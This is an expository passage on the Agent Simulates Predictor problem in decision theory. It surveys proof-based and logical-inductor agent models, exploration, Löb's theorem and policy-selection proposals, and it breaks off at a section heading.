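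The same commenter was still worried because PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 but doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. This gives the agent a single definite answer, which is wrong according to anyone who thinks the box would have been full if the agent had one-boxed. If PA proved both, the agent would have the familiar problem with false suppositions, and if it proved neither, the agent wouldn't know what one-boxing leads to.

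PA doesn't prove the second claim. If it did, the agent would find the proof when it searched for an action that provably yields $1,000,000, and would one-box. But PA also proves that one-boxing leads to $0, so it would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box. Since that would be false, PA would be unsound.

### The version with second-level oracles

In these two cases, only one party has a limit on proof length, so LaVictoire has to keep track of which proofs are short enough. LaVictoire also wrote up a cleaner version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, which removes the limit and gives each party an oracle, one more powerful than the other.

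The weaker oracle is an ordinary halting oracle, which can determine whether ZFC proves a given statement. The stronger oracle is used with a system called PA+Π₁. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check φ(n) for any particular n. Goldbach's conjecture is one example. "PA is consistent" is another, because it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction.

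PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. No ordinary program can list these axioms, but a program with a halting oracle can check whether a Π₁ statement is true by finding out whether a search for a counterexample ever halts. Determining whether PA+Π₁ proves a statement requires a second-level oracle, which can tell whether a program that uses a halting oracle will halt.

LaVictoire then proves a new lemma. For any statement φ built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that φ is equivalent to the statement "PA+Π₁ proves φ".

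One direction is the same as before, since ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. For the other direction, φ is logically equivalent to a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of Π₁ statements and negated Π₁ statements joined by "and". If φ is true, at least one alternative is true, and so is every part of it. Each true Π₁ statement in it is an axiom of PA+Π₁. For each true negation, some number is a counterexample to the Π₁ statement being negated, and PA can check that number by calculation. So PA+Π₁ proves the whole alternative, and therefore φ.

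The lemma covers the party with the weaker oracle. An agent that reasons in ZFC and checks the possible payoffs in descending order from $1,001,000 bases its choice on whether ZFC proves each of at most eight statements, one for each pairing of four payoffs with two actions. The claim that ZFC doesn't prove a given statement is Π₁, because it means that no number encodes a proof of it. The statement "the agent one-boxes" is therefore a Boolean combination of Π₁ statements.

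The two cases then go as before. If the agent has ZFC and the halting oracle, and the predictor has PA+Π₁ and the second-level oracle, the agent can prove that her prediction will match its choice. It finds no proof that a choice leads to $1,001,000, but it does find a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes and gets that amount. If they swap systems and oracles, the agent can prove what she predicted. The predictor proves in ZFC that the agent will two-box whichever prediction she makes, so she leaves the box empty.

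ZFC is much stronger than the argument requires. LaVictoire mentions that one could replace it with PA plus axioms to the effect that whatever PA proves is true. One would then have to show separately that this weaker system also proves PA+Π₁ sound.

This version also makes the caveat about consistency less reassuring. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π₁ statement, so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π₁. The losing agent can therefore prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but it still two-boxes. It can also prove that the predictor has a proof that it two-boxes, but it can't prove that this conclusion is true. If it could prove that it two-boxes, it could use the false supposition that it one-boxes to prove that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It would act on that proof and one-box, so its system would have proved something false.

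(This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that two systems can't each have an axiom that the other is consistent. ZFC can't prove that its own consistency is among the axioms of PA+Π₁, so the argument doesn't go through.)

### Trust and search power

| Model | Agent | Predictor | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev | Proofs up to length M | Proofs up to a much smaller length N, with an axiom that the agent's system is consistent | $1,000 |
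| LaVictoire, Case 1 | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length | $1,000,000 |
| LaVictoire, Case 2 | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N | $1,000 |
| Second-level, Case 1 | ZFC with a halting oracle | PA+Π₁ with a second-level oracle | $1,000,000 |
| Second-level, Case 2 | PA+Π₁ with a second-level oracle | ZFC with a halting oracle | $1,000 |

The agent wins when its axioms let it trust the predictor's reasoning, and loses when the predictor's axioms let her trust the agent's reasoning. But LaVictoire's swap changes both which of them can trust the other's reasoning and which can search further, so the two effects are worth examining separately.

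An agent has both advantages if it searches ZFC proofs of any length, with a halting oracle, while the predictor searches only PA proofs up to length N. The agent can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and can also retrace her run and prove what is in the box. It therefore two-boxes, whatever the predictor does. Trusting the predictor doesn't help an agent that also works out her prediction and acts on it.

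This predictor can't foresee the two-boxing, though. ZFC proves everything that PA proves, so if she could prove that the agent two-boxes, the agent could prove it as well. It could then prove, from the false supposition that it one-boxes, that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and it would one-box, which would make her theorem false. Since PA is sound, she has no such proof. She finds no proof of one-boxing either. The agent gets $1,000 only because she leaves the box empty by default when she can't prove what it will do.

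The longer search therefore makes the agent two-box, and the stronger axioms allow the predictor to predict this. Drescher's problem requires both, because its predictor is supposed to be right for good reasons. The theorems prove that his description is coherent and that particular UDT-style programs lose under it. They don't prove that every agent with enough computing power loses, since a program that always one-boxes still gets the million.

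Some contributors wondered whether the losses depend on how the predictor searches. In the exchange *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid*, one of them considers an agent that always does what the predictor predicts. If the predictor's proof system is sound, she can't have proofs of both one-boxing and two-boxing, but either proof could be the valid one, depending on how she searches. Her search method doesn't matter for the agent in LaVictoire's Case 2, because it two-boxes whichever prediction she makes.

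The exchange also discusses a predictor who looks only for a proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty if she finds none. She resembles FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but one contributor thought that a UDT agent would still two-box against this predictor unless it too looked only for proofs of that kind. Another replied that this would depend on the details of the agent. The first contributor is right about the agent in Case 2. PA can retrace this predictor's run just as it can the original one's, so the agent again proves what is in the box before it chooses, and then proves that taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more.

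## Can the agent win by deciding before it has simulated the predictor?

An agent that searches proofs in order of length checks many short ones before it reaches the enormous proof that retraces the predictor's computation. Until then, it doesn't know what is in the opaque box. If it decided to one-box at that stage and stopped searching, the predictor might be able to foresee this, in which case the agent would get $1,000,000.

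When Slepnev posted ASP in 2011, a reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some limit leads to only $1,000. Another contributor replied that the agent could prove this but couldn't act on it. Slepnev's agent takes whichever action has the highest proved payoff, and its code has no rule for discarding a proof that is too long. An agent that found the long proof and ignored it would still win. The reader then suggested letting proofs refer to their own length. The agent could work out that acting on a long proof gets it $1,000 or nothing, while acting on a short one gets it $1,000,000, and choose accordingly. Slepnev said he would love a decision theory that did this automatically, but his formal version didn't.

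Wei Dai had sketched a theory of this kind in January 2011. In his UDT2, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, the agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how many steps of computation to spend first. It interrupts its reasoning at intervals and asks what would happen if it became each possible program right now. One of these programs keeps thinking and asks again later.

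Wei Dai's main example was the Prisoner's Dilemma in which player B can simulate player A. Suppose A quickly turns into a program K, which simulates both original players and cooperates only if both of them turned into K within a time limit. If B simulates A and discovers this, B does best to become K as well instead of defecting, because A will defect otherwise. Wei Dai thought that UDT2 also solves ASP, but he skipped the details, and when he reposted the idea he said he wasn't very happy with it. UDT2 relies on an unspecified "math intuition module" to work out what follows from each option, so nobody can prove what a UDT2 agent would do.

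### The limited predictor problem

Slepnev found an easier problem in which the agent also does worse if it thinks for too long. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. She fills the opaque box if the program has one-boxed by then, and leaves it empty if the program has two-boxed or is still running. Wei Dai's earlier variant, with a simulation of 10^100 steps, is an example. The predictor doesn't have to prove anything, so her prediction is sure to be right if the agent finishes in time.

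A program that one-boxes immediately will win for almost any N. But Slepnev wanted a general-purpose agent, one that reads the code of U() and works out what to do. He first thought he could write one that would win whenever N was above some fixed bound. Whether this is possible turned out to depend on how the agent searches for proofs and on the exact value of N.

An agent with a halting oracle can win this way. Slepnev used an agent that first takes any action PA proves it won't take, and otherwise takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The oracle does the hard computation instantly, so the agent only makes a few queries and provably stops within a certain number of steps. The predictor's simulation includes these queries. If N is above the agent's running time, PA proves that the simulation will finish and give the right answer. PA therefore also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000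 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

An oracle didn't help the losing agent in LaVictoire's Case 2, because that agent could prove what was in the box. Here, the predictor runs a copy of the agent, so if PA proved that she predicted one-boxing, it would also prove that the agent doesn't two-box. That proof would make the agent two-box in its first step, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

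Without an oracle, an agent has to search for proofs itself, which takes time. Slepnev showed that such an agent loses for most values of N. A number is *algorithmically random* if no program that produces it is much shorter than the number written in binary. Most numbers are algorithmically random, because there are far fewer short programs than long numbers. For example, fewer than one in 500 of the numbers with 100 binary digits have a program shorter than 90 binary digits.

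If N is random, the predictor's source code must be more than about log₂ N bits long, because it has to specify N. A proof about what U() returns has to contain the code of U(), which includes the predictor's code, so the proof is longer still. Suppose N has 100 binary digits. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and N is smaller than 2^100. An agent that checks every string in order of length will therefore take more than N steps to reach a useful proof, so the predictor gives up and leaves the box empty. Making N larger doesn't help, because a larger random number takes more bits to write down, and each extra bit doubles the number of strings to search.

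This result concerns agents that search exhaustively. A better proof search might find the right proof much sooner, and a program that always one-boxes doesn't need a proof.

### Controlling one's own running time

Some huge numbers have very short definitions. For instance, 10^(10^(10^10)) takes only a few symbols to write, although nobody could write out its digits. Slepnev designed an agent that wins when N is a number of this sort. It is a modified version of the one in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which works like this:

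1. Search for proofs of the form "A() = a implies U() = u" until there is at least one for every action a.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than f(L), where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L, for a proof that A() ≠ a for some action a. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Step 2 blocks silly proofs in much the same way as the first step of the agent with the oracle does. In Newcomb's problem, a silly proof that one-boxing leads to $0 would combine with the honest proof to show that the agent doesn't one-box. This combined proof is likely to be shorter than 10^L symbols, so the agent would find it without an oracle. The safeguard could fail if a silly proof were exponentially shorter than the honest one. The post says somebody could probably construct such a problem, but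 it doesn't give an example.

For the limited predictor problem, Slepnev's agent looks for proofs that also mention how long it runs:

```
if A() = a and runtime(A) < g(L), then U() = u
```

Here g(L) is an upper bound on the agent's total running time if it acts on proofs of length L. The agent can calculate this bound because its code is simple enough. By acting on such a proof, the agent makes both suppositions true, since it takes action a and does so within g(L) steps.

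If g(L) is less than N, the proof for one-boxing is easy. If the agent one-boxes in fewer than g(L) steps, the predictor's simulation finishes in time, so she fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. Proving this doesn't require retracing the agent's run.

The bound g(L) is extremely large. Suppose that f(L) = 10^L and that the agent writes proofs in an alphabet of 50 symbols. In step 2, it has to check every string shorter than 10^L symbols. There are about 50^(10^L) of these, which is doubly exponential in L. Even with L = 3, the agent has to check every string shorter than 1,000 symbols, or roughly 10^1697 strings. But if N is 10^(10^(10^10)), g(L) stays below N as long as L is less than about ten billion symbols, which is ample for a short argument about a short program.

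Wei Dai's limit of 10^100 steps also has a short definition, but it is much too small for this agent. An agent that checks every string in order gets through only those of up to 58 symbols in that time, and the code for U() alone is longer than that. So a large range of limits would be generous for a sensible reasoner but too small for this agent.

Some of the slowness comes from the safeguard. One reader of the post thought f(L) = L + 1 would be enough. The reply was that this should work in practice, but that a fast-growing f makes it easier to prove things about the agent. With f(L) = L + 1, g(L) would be roughly 50^L, which is only singly exponential.

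Another reader doubted that the agent needed to mention its running time, since any proof about U() takes it into account implicitly. Slepnev wasn't sure either. Without the extra supposition, the agent would have to prove that it stops in time, which might require proving that it will find a certain proof. Even if the agent can prove a statement, there may be no short proof that it will do so. The reader came to think that the necessary proof was not obviously short, but neither of them showed that it was too long.

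Wei Dai had noted that payoffs can depend on more than an agent's final output. Slepnev added that a cleverly written program can also control other facts about itself, such as its running time or memory use. His agent handles problems where the payoff depends on the action and the running time, and where taking the same action sooner never lowers the payoff.

ASP is harder than this. Slepnev said that the agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits* still fails on it. The predictor doesn't run the agent under a time limit, so finishing quickly isn't enough. The predictor also has to be able to prove what the agent does.

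### Nesov's diagonal method

Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent in ASP should make its decision using a small fraction of its computing power, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. Slepnev thought this might lead to a solution but didn't know how to formalize it. Nesov tried to formalize it in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), using a trick from the theory of computation.

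The trick explains why no ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can use the same trick against a weaker predictor if it has enough computing power to simulate that predictor.

Nesov first has the agent use the trick on itself to avoid silly proofs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the honest proofs about the two actions are each at most 1,000 symbols long. The agent searches all proofs up to slightly more than 2,000 symbols, and if it finds one that shows what it will do, it does something else. This limit is high enough to catch any combination of an honest proof with a silly one of up to 1,000 symbols.

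A commenter objected that raising the limit changes the agent's code, which could make proofs about the agent longer and require raising the limit again. Nesov agreed that this was possible. The method requires a bound on the length of the honest proofs that still holds after the limit is set.

In ASP, the agent uses the trick to prevent itself from finding out the prediction too soon:

1. The predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if she doesn't find one. If her system is sound, she predicts one-boxing only when the agent really will one-box.
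2. For its first M steps, the agent searches for a proof that she predicts one-boxing. If it finds one, it two-boxes.
3. If it did find one, her prediction would be wrong. So if both systems are sound, the agent can't learn within M steps that the box is full.
4. The agent may still be able to prove that *if* it one-boxes, she predicts one-boxing. If so, it one-boxes at once.
5. A decision this early is relatively easy to predict, so the predictor may be able to prove that the agent one-boxes.

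Slepnev objected that the predictor would surely predict two-boxing, since the agent intends to two-box as soon as it learns that the box is full. Wei Dai made the objection more precise. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, the agent can prove this by retracing her computation, and threatening to two-box doesn't invalidate the proof. Nesov answered that M is tiny compared with the agent's potential computing power, and that the agent decides long before it could finish simulating her.

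This seems to answer the objection adequately, but it means that the agent wins mainly because it decides early. If M were large enough for the agent to simulate the predictor, a prediction of one-boxing would make the agent two-box, so a sound predictor would never predict one-boxing. The trick keeps the agent from finding the prediction by a shortcut, and it must stop before the agent can find the prediction by simulation.

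Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. The agent would need to recognize the predictor somewhere inside U(), which he thought might be a fatal problem. Nesov suggested that the agent could treat every fact this way, as long as it could still predict each fact assuming that it takes a particular action. He thought this might even be a good definition of controlling a fact. He listed it as an open problem, along with formalizing the analysis of ASP and proving that the agent gets the million.

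A related difficulty with step 5 is that an agent that contradicts any short proof about its own action ensures that its own system has no such proof. The predictor may still be able to prove what the agent will do, because her system is stronger, and a statement with a short proof in her system may have only a very long one in the agent's. She can also use longer proofs than the agent guards against, for example by searching far enough to retrace the agent's whole short run. These two points answer a reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* who thought the difficulty ruled out an early solution to ASP, because the agent could quickly prove anything the predictor could.

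### Early enough to be predictable, late enough to trust the predictor

A comment on *Predictable Exploration*, a post about how agents can learn the consequences of their actions by trying them, gives a version of ASP in which stopping early clearly works. The predictor has time T₁ to search for a proof that the agent one-boxes, using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The agent reasons in PA and has a much longer time, T₂.

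Suppose the agent spends only a time T₀ deciding, where T₀ is much shorter than T₁. It can then reason that if it one-boxes, some proof that it one-boxes is short enough for the predictor to find, so it will get $1,000,000. It needs to know only that she will find the proof, not whether her axioms are true. It finds no proof of a higher payoff in the time it has, so it one-boxes and wins.

However, an agent that always stops at T₀ would do badly on problems that reward longer thought. A general-purpose agent has to work out that this is a case for stopping. According to the comment, it would have to reason as follows: "If I one-box now, the predictor can prove it, and I get the million. If I wait, she can't, and I get $1,000 at most." This reasoning only works at a moment when two conditions hold together:

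- It is early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still foresee its action.
- It is late enough for the agent to see that her predictions are sound, so that it can never get the money from both boxes.

Without the second condition, the agent can't rule out that waiting would get it $1,001,000. The comment's author thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

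Löb's theorem limits when a formal system can prove that its own proofs are correct. For any statement P, PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true" only if PA proves P. So PA can't prove that a PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture would imply the conjecture is true, unless it can prove the conjecture itself. If P is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

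The bounded version limits the length of proofs. Roughly, suppose a system can prove, in far fewer than k symbols, that if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P is true. Then it can also prove P in at most k symbols.

In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, uses this kind of reasoning to analyse a program that searches for a proof that it returns 1 and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise, it tries the same with 2 and then 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0. The code shows that the program returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does. If the length limit is large enough, it follows that there is such a proof, so the program finds it and returns 1.

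The comment on *Predictable Exploration* doesn't explain how the theorem applies to ASP, but the argument is presumably as follows. Let P be the statement that the agent one-boxes, and let k be the length of the longest proof the predictor can check. To trust her, the agent must prove that if she has a proof of P, then P is true. If it could do so with a proof much shorter than k, the bounded theorem would give it a short proof of P itself. The agent could then prove that it one-boxes before deciding. From the false supposition that it two-boxes, it could also prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it acted on that proof, P would be false. So a sound agent can't trust the predictor this early.

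The agent may be able to trust the predictor later, using a longer proof. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* cited a result that standard set theory can prove, for each number n, that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. The length of this proof grows only as a fixed power of n. But finding even a proof of about k symbols by exhaustive search takes as many steps as the predictor's entire search. By then the agent has been running for so long that she can't retrace its run in k symbols, so she can't predict it that way.

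This makes it doubtful that a suitable moment exists, but doesn't prove that there isn't one. An agent might find the right proof without an exhaustive search, and a predictor can sometimes foresee the result of a long computation without going through every step, as the predictor does when the agent two-boxes in Slepnev's original model.

One reply to the comment pointed out that an agent that decides early can still decide to postpone its choice, but one that decides late can't go back and choose sooner. This favours deciding as early as possible, if the agent already knows enough to decide sensibly. The comment's author thought a suitable moment was much more likely to exist for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, because they can learn to trust a stronger system's predictions without proving that the system is sound.

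## Does the failure persist when the agent is uncertain about mathematics?

A proof-based agent can't use a statement without a proof, whereas a mathematician can think an unproved conjecture is 90% likely and plan accordingly. But the obvious designs for agents that reason like the mathematician still two-box, because an agent can be uncertain about mathematics in general and still know exactly what the predictor predicted.

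### Logical inductors

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then, in the textbook sense of "implies", 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

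*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a weaker standard based on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day, a theorem prover publishes new proofs, and programs that can see the prices trade for profit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits in the long run while risking only a limited sum.

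For example, suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, and shares in the three possible answers for some input cost 90 cents in total. A trader can buy one of each and collect $1 when the answer comes out. If the prices stayed this wrong on later inputs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So the three prices for later inputs come to total about $1 long before anyone runs the program on them. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes a mathematician like Ramanujan whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor starts giving his new conjectures high probabilities well before it can check them.

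*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. But the known algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern only the long run.

The market also trades sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy it if the price were clearly lower, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly higher, since it would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 80 cents, and get so close that no efficient trader can tell which side a price will fall on.

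### An agent that tries every action

The simplest agent built on a logical inductor faces a long series of similar decisions, one a day, and each time takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. It is a version of EDT, so it has trouble evaluating actions that it is sure it won't take.

The conditional expectations come from bets that the market cancels if the condition turns out to be false. Suppose a wealthy trader bets that one-boxing leads to nothing. If the agent believes this and never one-boxes, the market cancels the bet every time and the trader never loses any money. The agent can therefore go on avoiding a good action forever because of a false belief that it never tests. (The *five-and-ten problem* is the standard example.)

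The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means taking every action with some small probability ε so that the bets about it sometimes count. If the possible actions are 5 and 10, the agent follows this rule:

```
if P(A = 5) < ε:   return 5
if P(A = 10) < ε:  return 10
otherwise:         return the action with the higher
                   conditional expected utility
```

Here P is the agent's own probability, taken from that day's prices. Suppose the agent would normally take 10. It takes 5 if the price of "A = 5" is below ε, and 10 if the price is above ε. The sentence "A = 5" then behaves like the one about 80 cents. Its price settles very close to ε, the agent takes 5 on roughly a fraction ε of the days, and no efficient trader can predict which days.

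One reader suggested a gentler remedy: paying traders to bet that every action might happen. The market would then always assign each action a probability of at least ε, and the agent wouldn't have to take bad actions. But this wouldn't bankrupt the misguided trader, because conditional bets lose money only when their condition comes true. So the agent still has to take the action occasionally. With ε = 0.01, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions takes an action it thinks is bad about ten times, and one of these could be a disaster.

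### Garrabrant's example

Scott Garrabrant showed that an exploring agent still loses in a simple relative of Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses 5 or 10, and its utility is

```
U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000
```

Taking 5 corresponds to one-boxing. The extra 5 from taking 10 corresponds to the $1,000 in the transparent box. The term 100 × P(A = 5) corresponds to the opaque box, which contains more money when the predictor is more confident of one-boxing. The predictor's forecast is the agent's own probability that it will take 5.

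A logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices, so the agent can look up this probability, p, before it chooses, and p is the same whichever action it considers. Its expected utility is (5 + 100p)/1000 conditional on taking 5 and (10 + 100p)/1000 conditional on taking 10. The second is higher by 0.005 whatever p is, so the agent takes 10 except when it explores, and p settles near ε.

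With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

| Agent's usual action | p | Utility when it takes 5 | Utility when it takes 10 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 | about 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 | about 0.104 |

An agent that usually took 5 would do more than nine times as well. But Garrabrant's agent treats p as fixed, so it only compares the two utilities within a row, and 10 is better in each row.

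Exploration makes matters worse because it gives the agent seemingly solid evidence for this comparison. Suppose the agent usually takes 5 at first. On the rare days when it explores, it takes 10 and gets 0.109 instead of 0.104. It learns that 10 yields more and takes it more often. As the market adjusts, p falls, and so does the utility of both actions. After that, the agent gets only 0.006 when it tries 5, so it has no reason to switch back.

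Nobody can foresee when the agent will explore, so the predictor makes the same forecast on those days as on any other, and the forecast looks independent of the action. Garrabrant points out that an agent which explores can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. These two reasons can differ in how long they take to compute and how easy they are to predict. The agent collects evidence about taking 5 unpredictably, then uses it to judge what would happen if it took 5 routinely.

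He expects the same thing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose both start out cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict it and cooperates, so the agent finds that defecting gives it a better outcome. It defects more often, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too. The agent observes that its opponent cooperates less, but treats this as a change in the world unrelated to its own choice.

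A predictor who was powerful enough to foresee the exploration would teach the agent the right lesson. On days when it explored by taking 5, she would forecast 5 and the utility would be (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105. On days when it took 10, she would forecast 10 and the utility would be only 0.010. The agent would then learn to take 5. (Garrabrant's second obstacle, which concerns agents that would do better to ignore something they have calculated, remains even against a predictor like this.)

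The predictor in his example has exactly the same beliefs as the agent, whereas in ASP she is weaker. So an agent can lose in this way without having more computing power than the predictor, as long as it knows what she predicts and she can't tell when it will explore.

### Agent Simulates Predictor with two stages of one market

Demski gives a version of ASP for inductors in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs its market up to day n. The predictor runs a market only up to an earlier day m and uses that day's prices to estimate how likely the agent is to one-box. If m is small enough compared with n, the agent has time to rerun the predictor's whole calculation and learn the exact prediction.

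The predictor might fill the opaque box only if she assigns at least 95% probability to the agent one-boxing, or she might fill it in proportion to that probability. She may be wrong in a particular round, but she predicts well in the long run. If the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the early market eventually predicts that choice correctly every time.

The exploring agent does badly under both rules. It knows how much is in the box, and two-boxing always gets it $1,000 more, so it two-boxes except when it explores. With ε = 0.01, the predictor comes to think there is about a 1% chance that the agent will one-box. Under the 95% rule she leaves the box empty, and the agent usually gets $1,000. Under the proportional rule she puts in about $10,000, and the agent usually gets about $11,000. If the agent one-boxed in 99% of rounds instead, she would put in the full $1,000,000 under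 the first rule and about $990,000 under the second.

In the proof models, the agent could search further and the predictor had stronger axioms. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the distinction between these two kinds of strength disappears for logical inductors, because an inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger proof systems. Demski therefore only has to specify how long each inductor's market has run.

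The claim about trust relies on a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. Suppose an inductor's theorem prover uses only PA, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If ZFC is consistent, then by day n the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. But given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent systems, the inductor promptly learns to give their consistency a low probability, even if the shortest contradiction in each is extremely long. It never becomes certain that ZFC is free of contradictions of every length.

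The limited kind of trust is enough for believing predictions. Suppose ZFC proved that a program returns 1 when it actually returns 2. ZFC could also prove that the program returns 2 by retracing its run, and the two proofs would form a contradiction whose length one can estimate in advance. An agent confident that there are no contradictions of that length can be equally confident that a short enough ZFC proof about the program is right.

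This is why a commenter on *Predictable Exploration* thought that agents that use probabilities were better able to decide early. An inductor can become 99.9% sure of the predictor's conclusions without proving them. However, this trust only helps an agent that hasn't yet worked out the prediction. An agent that waits until day n to compare its options already knows how much is in the box, so a general belief in the predictor's accuracy no longer affects the comparison.

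### Uncertainty about the predictor's axioms

An earlier proposal relied directly on this kind of trust. MIRI (2016) listed the post, *An Approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor Problem*, apparently by Alex Mennen, in its May newsletter. Its agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and takes the action with the highest conditional expected payoff. If her axioms are consistent, whatever she proves about the agent's choice is true. So an agent that thinks they are very probably consistent can expect close to $1,000,000 from one-boxing and not much more than $1,000 from two-boxing.

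But this assumes that the agent's opinion of the axioms stays the same when it considers two-boxing. A commenter suggested that the agent might instead reason that if it two-boxes, it has either made a stupid mistake or found that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the agent one-boxes, so a predictor who fills the box whenever she finds such a proof would fill it regardless. Two-boxing would then get the agent $1,001,000.

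Suppose, for example, that the agent thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of two-boxing because the axioms are inconsistent, and the same chance of two-boxing by mistake when they are consistent. Conditional on two-boxing, the probability that the box is full is 1/2, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $501,000. One-boxing is worth almost $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes.

Now suppose the agent trusts itself more and puts the chance of a mistake at one in ten billion. It then assigns a probability of about 0.9999 to the box being full, conditional on two-boxing, so two-boxing has an expected value of about $1,000,900. The agent therefore two-boxes, although it still thinks the axioms are almost certainly consistent. If the axioms are consistent, the predictor will have foreseen this choice and left the box empty.

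The agent was wrong to trust itself here, since it made a mistake it had considered very unlikely. But a good decision theory should allow an agent to trust itself and be right. The proposal's author had no proof that the algorithm one-boxes, and came to see the worry as more serious than it first seemed. The algorithm appeared to behave sensibly only if the agent didn't trust itself too much, which would be terrible in problems where it makes a series of decisions and has to rely on its later choices. The author would have liked to replace conditional expectations with something closer to a counterfactual, but couldn't specify it coherently. So the proposal runs into the same open problem as FDT, though it uses probabilities instead of proofs.

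### Predictable exploration

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski proposes letting other parties predict the trials. Suppose the agent in Garrabrant's example takes 5 on every hundredth day, on a schedule that anybody can follow. On those days p is close to 1 and the agent gets about 0.105. On the other days it takes 10, p is close to 0, and it gets about 0.010. These trials show what happens when the agent takes 5 predictably.

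But the agent can follow the schedule too. On an ordinary day, the agent is practically certain that it won't take 5, so its expectations conditional on taking 5 may be worthless. One trader might extrapolate from the scheduled trials and bet that taking 5 would yield 0.105. Another might hold p at 0 and bet that it would yield 0.005. The agent takes 10, the market cancels both bets, and neither trader loses anything. So the agent may never learn to apply the results of the scheduled trials to ordinary days.

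Demski sees another difficulty in games against other players. An agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma on a known schedule encourages its opponent to defect on those days, so the agent will probably learn to defect. He suggests trying out conditional strategies instead of single actions. His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. With the payoffs in Wei Dai's version of the game, an opponent who cooperates with probability q against NicerBot gets about 4q + 1 dollars on average, so always cooperating earns about $5 and never cooperating earns about $1.

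This works only if the opponent recognizes that NicerBot's behaviour depends on its own. Demski notes that inductor versions of both EDT and CDT would defect, much as Garrabrant's agent takes 10 whatever p is. A cleverer opponent might also defect, hoping to teach the agent an even more generous strategy.

Another commenter on *Predictable Exploration* compared ordinary exploration with the rule that an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Both cut the link between the agent's action and anything that predicts it. An agent wants this in matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's choice. In ASP, the agent needs to keep the link, because it gets the million only if the predictor can foresee that it will one-box. The commenter wanted agents to choose predictably which links to keep and which to cut, but didn't know how agents could learn the consequences of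 each choice.

Demski has a partial fix for the problem with schedules, which he calls somewhat unprincipled. The agent decides using the prices from an earlier day, and explores in a way that can't be predicted from them. Its conditional expectations then rest on real trials, as they do with ordinary exploration. But anybody who has run the market for longer can foresee the trials and respond to them. In ASP, the agent has to decide early enough for the predictor to reproduce its decision.

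An agent that stops at an early day is less intelligent and wastes its remaining computing power. Demski therefore uses the early market to choose only a policy, which determines how the agent will use the later prices when it acts.

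## Does choosing a policy early solve the problem?

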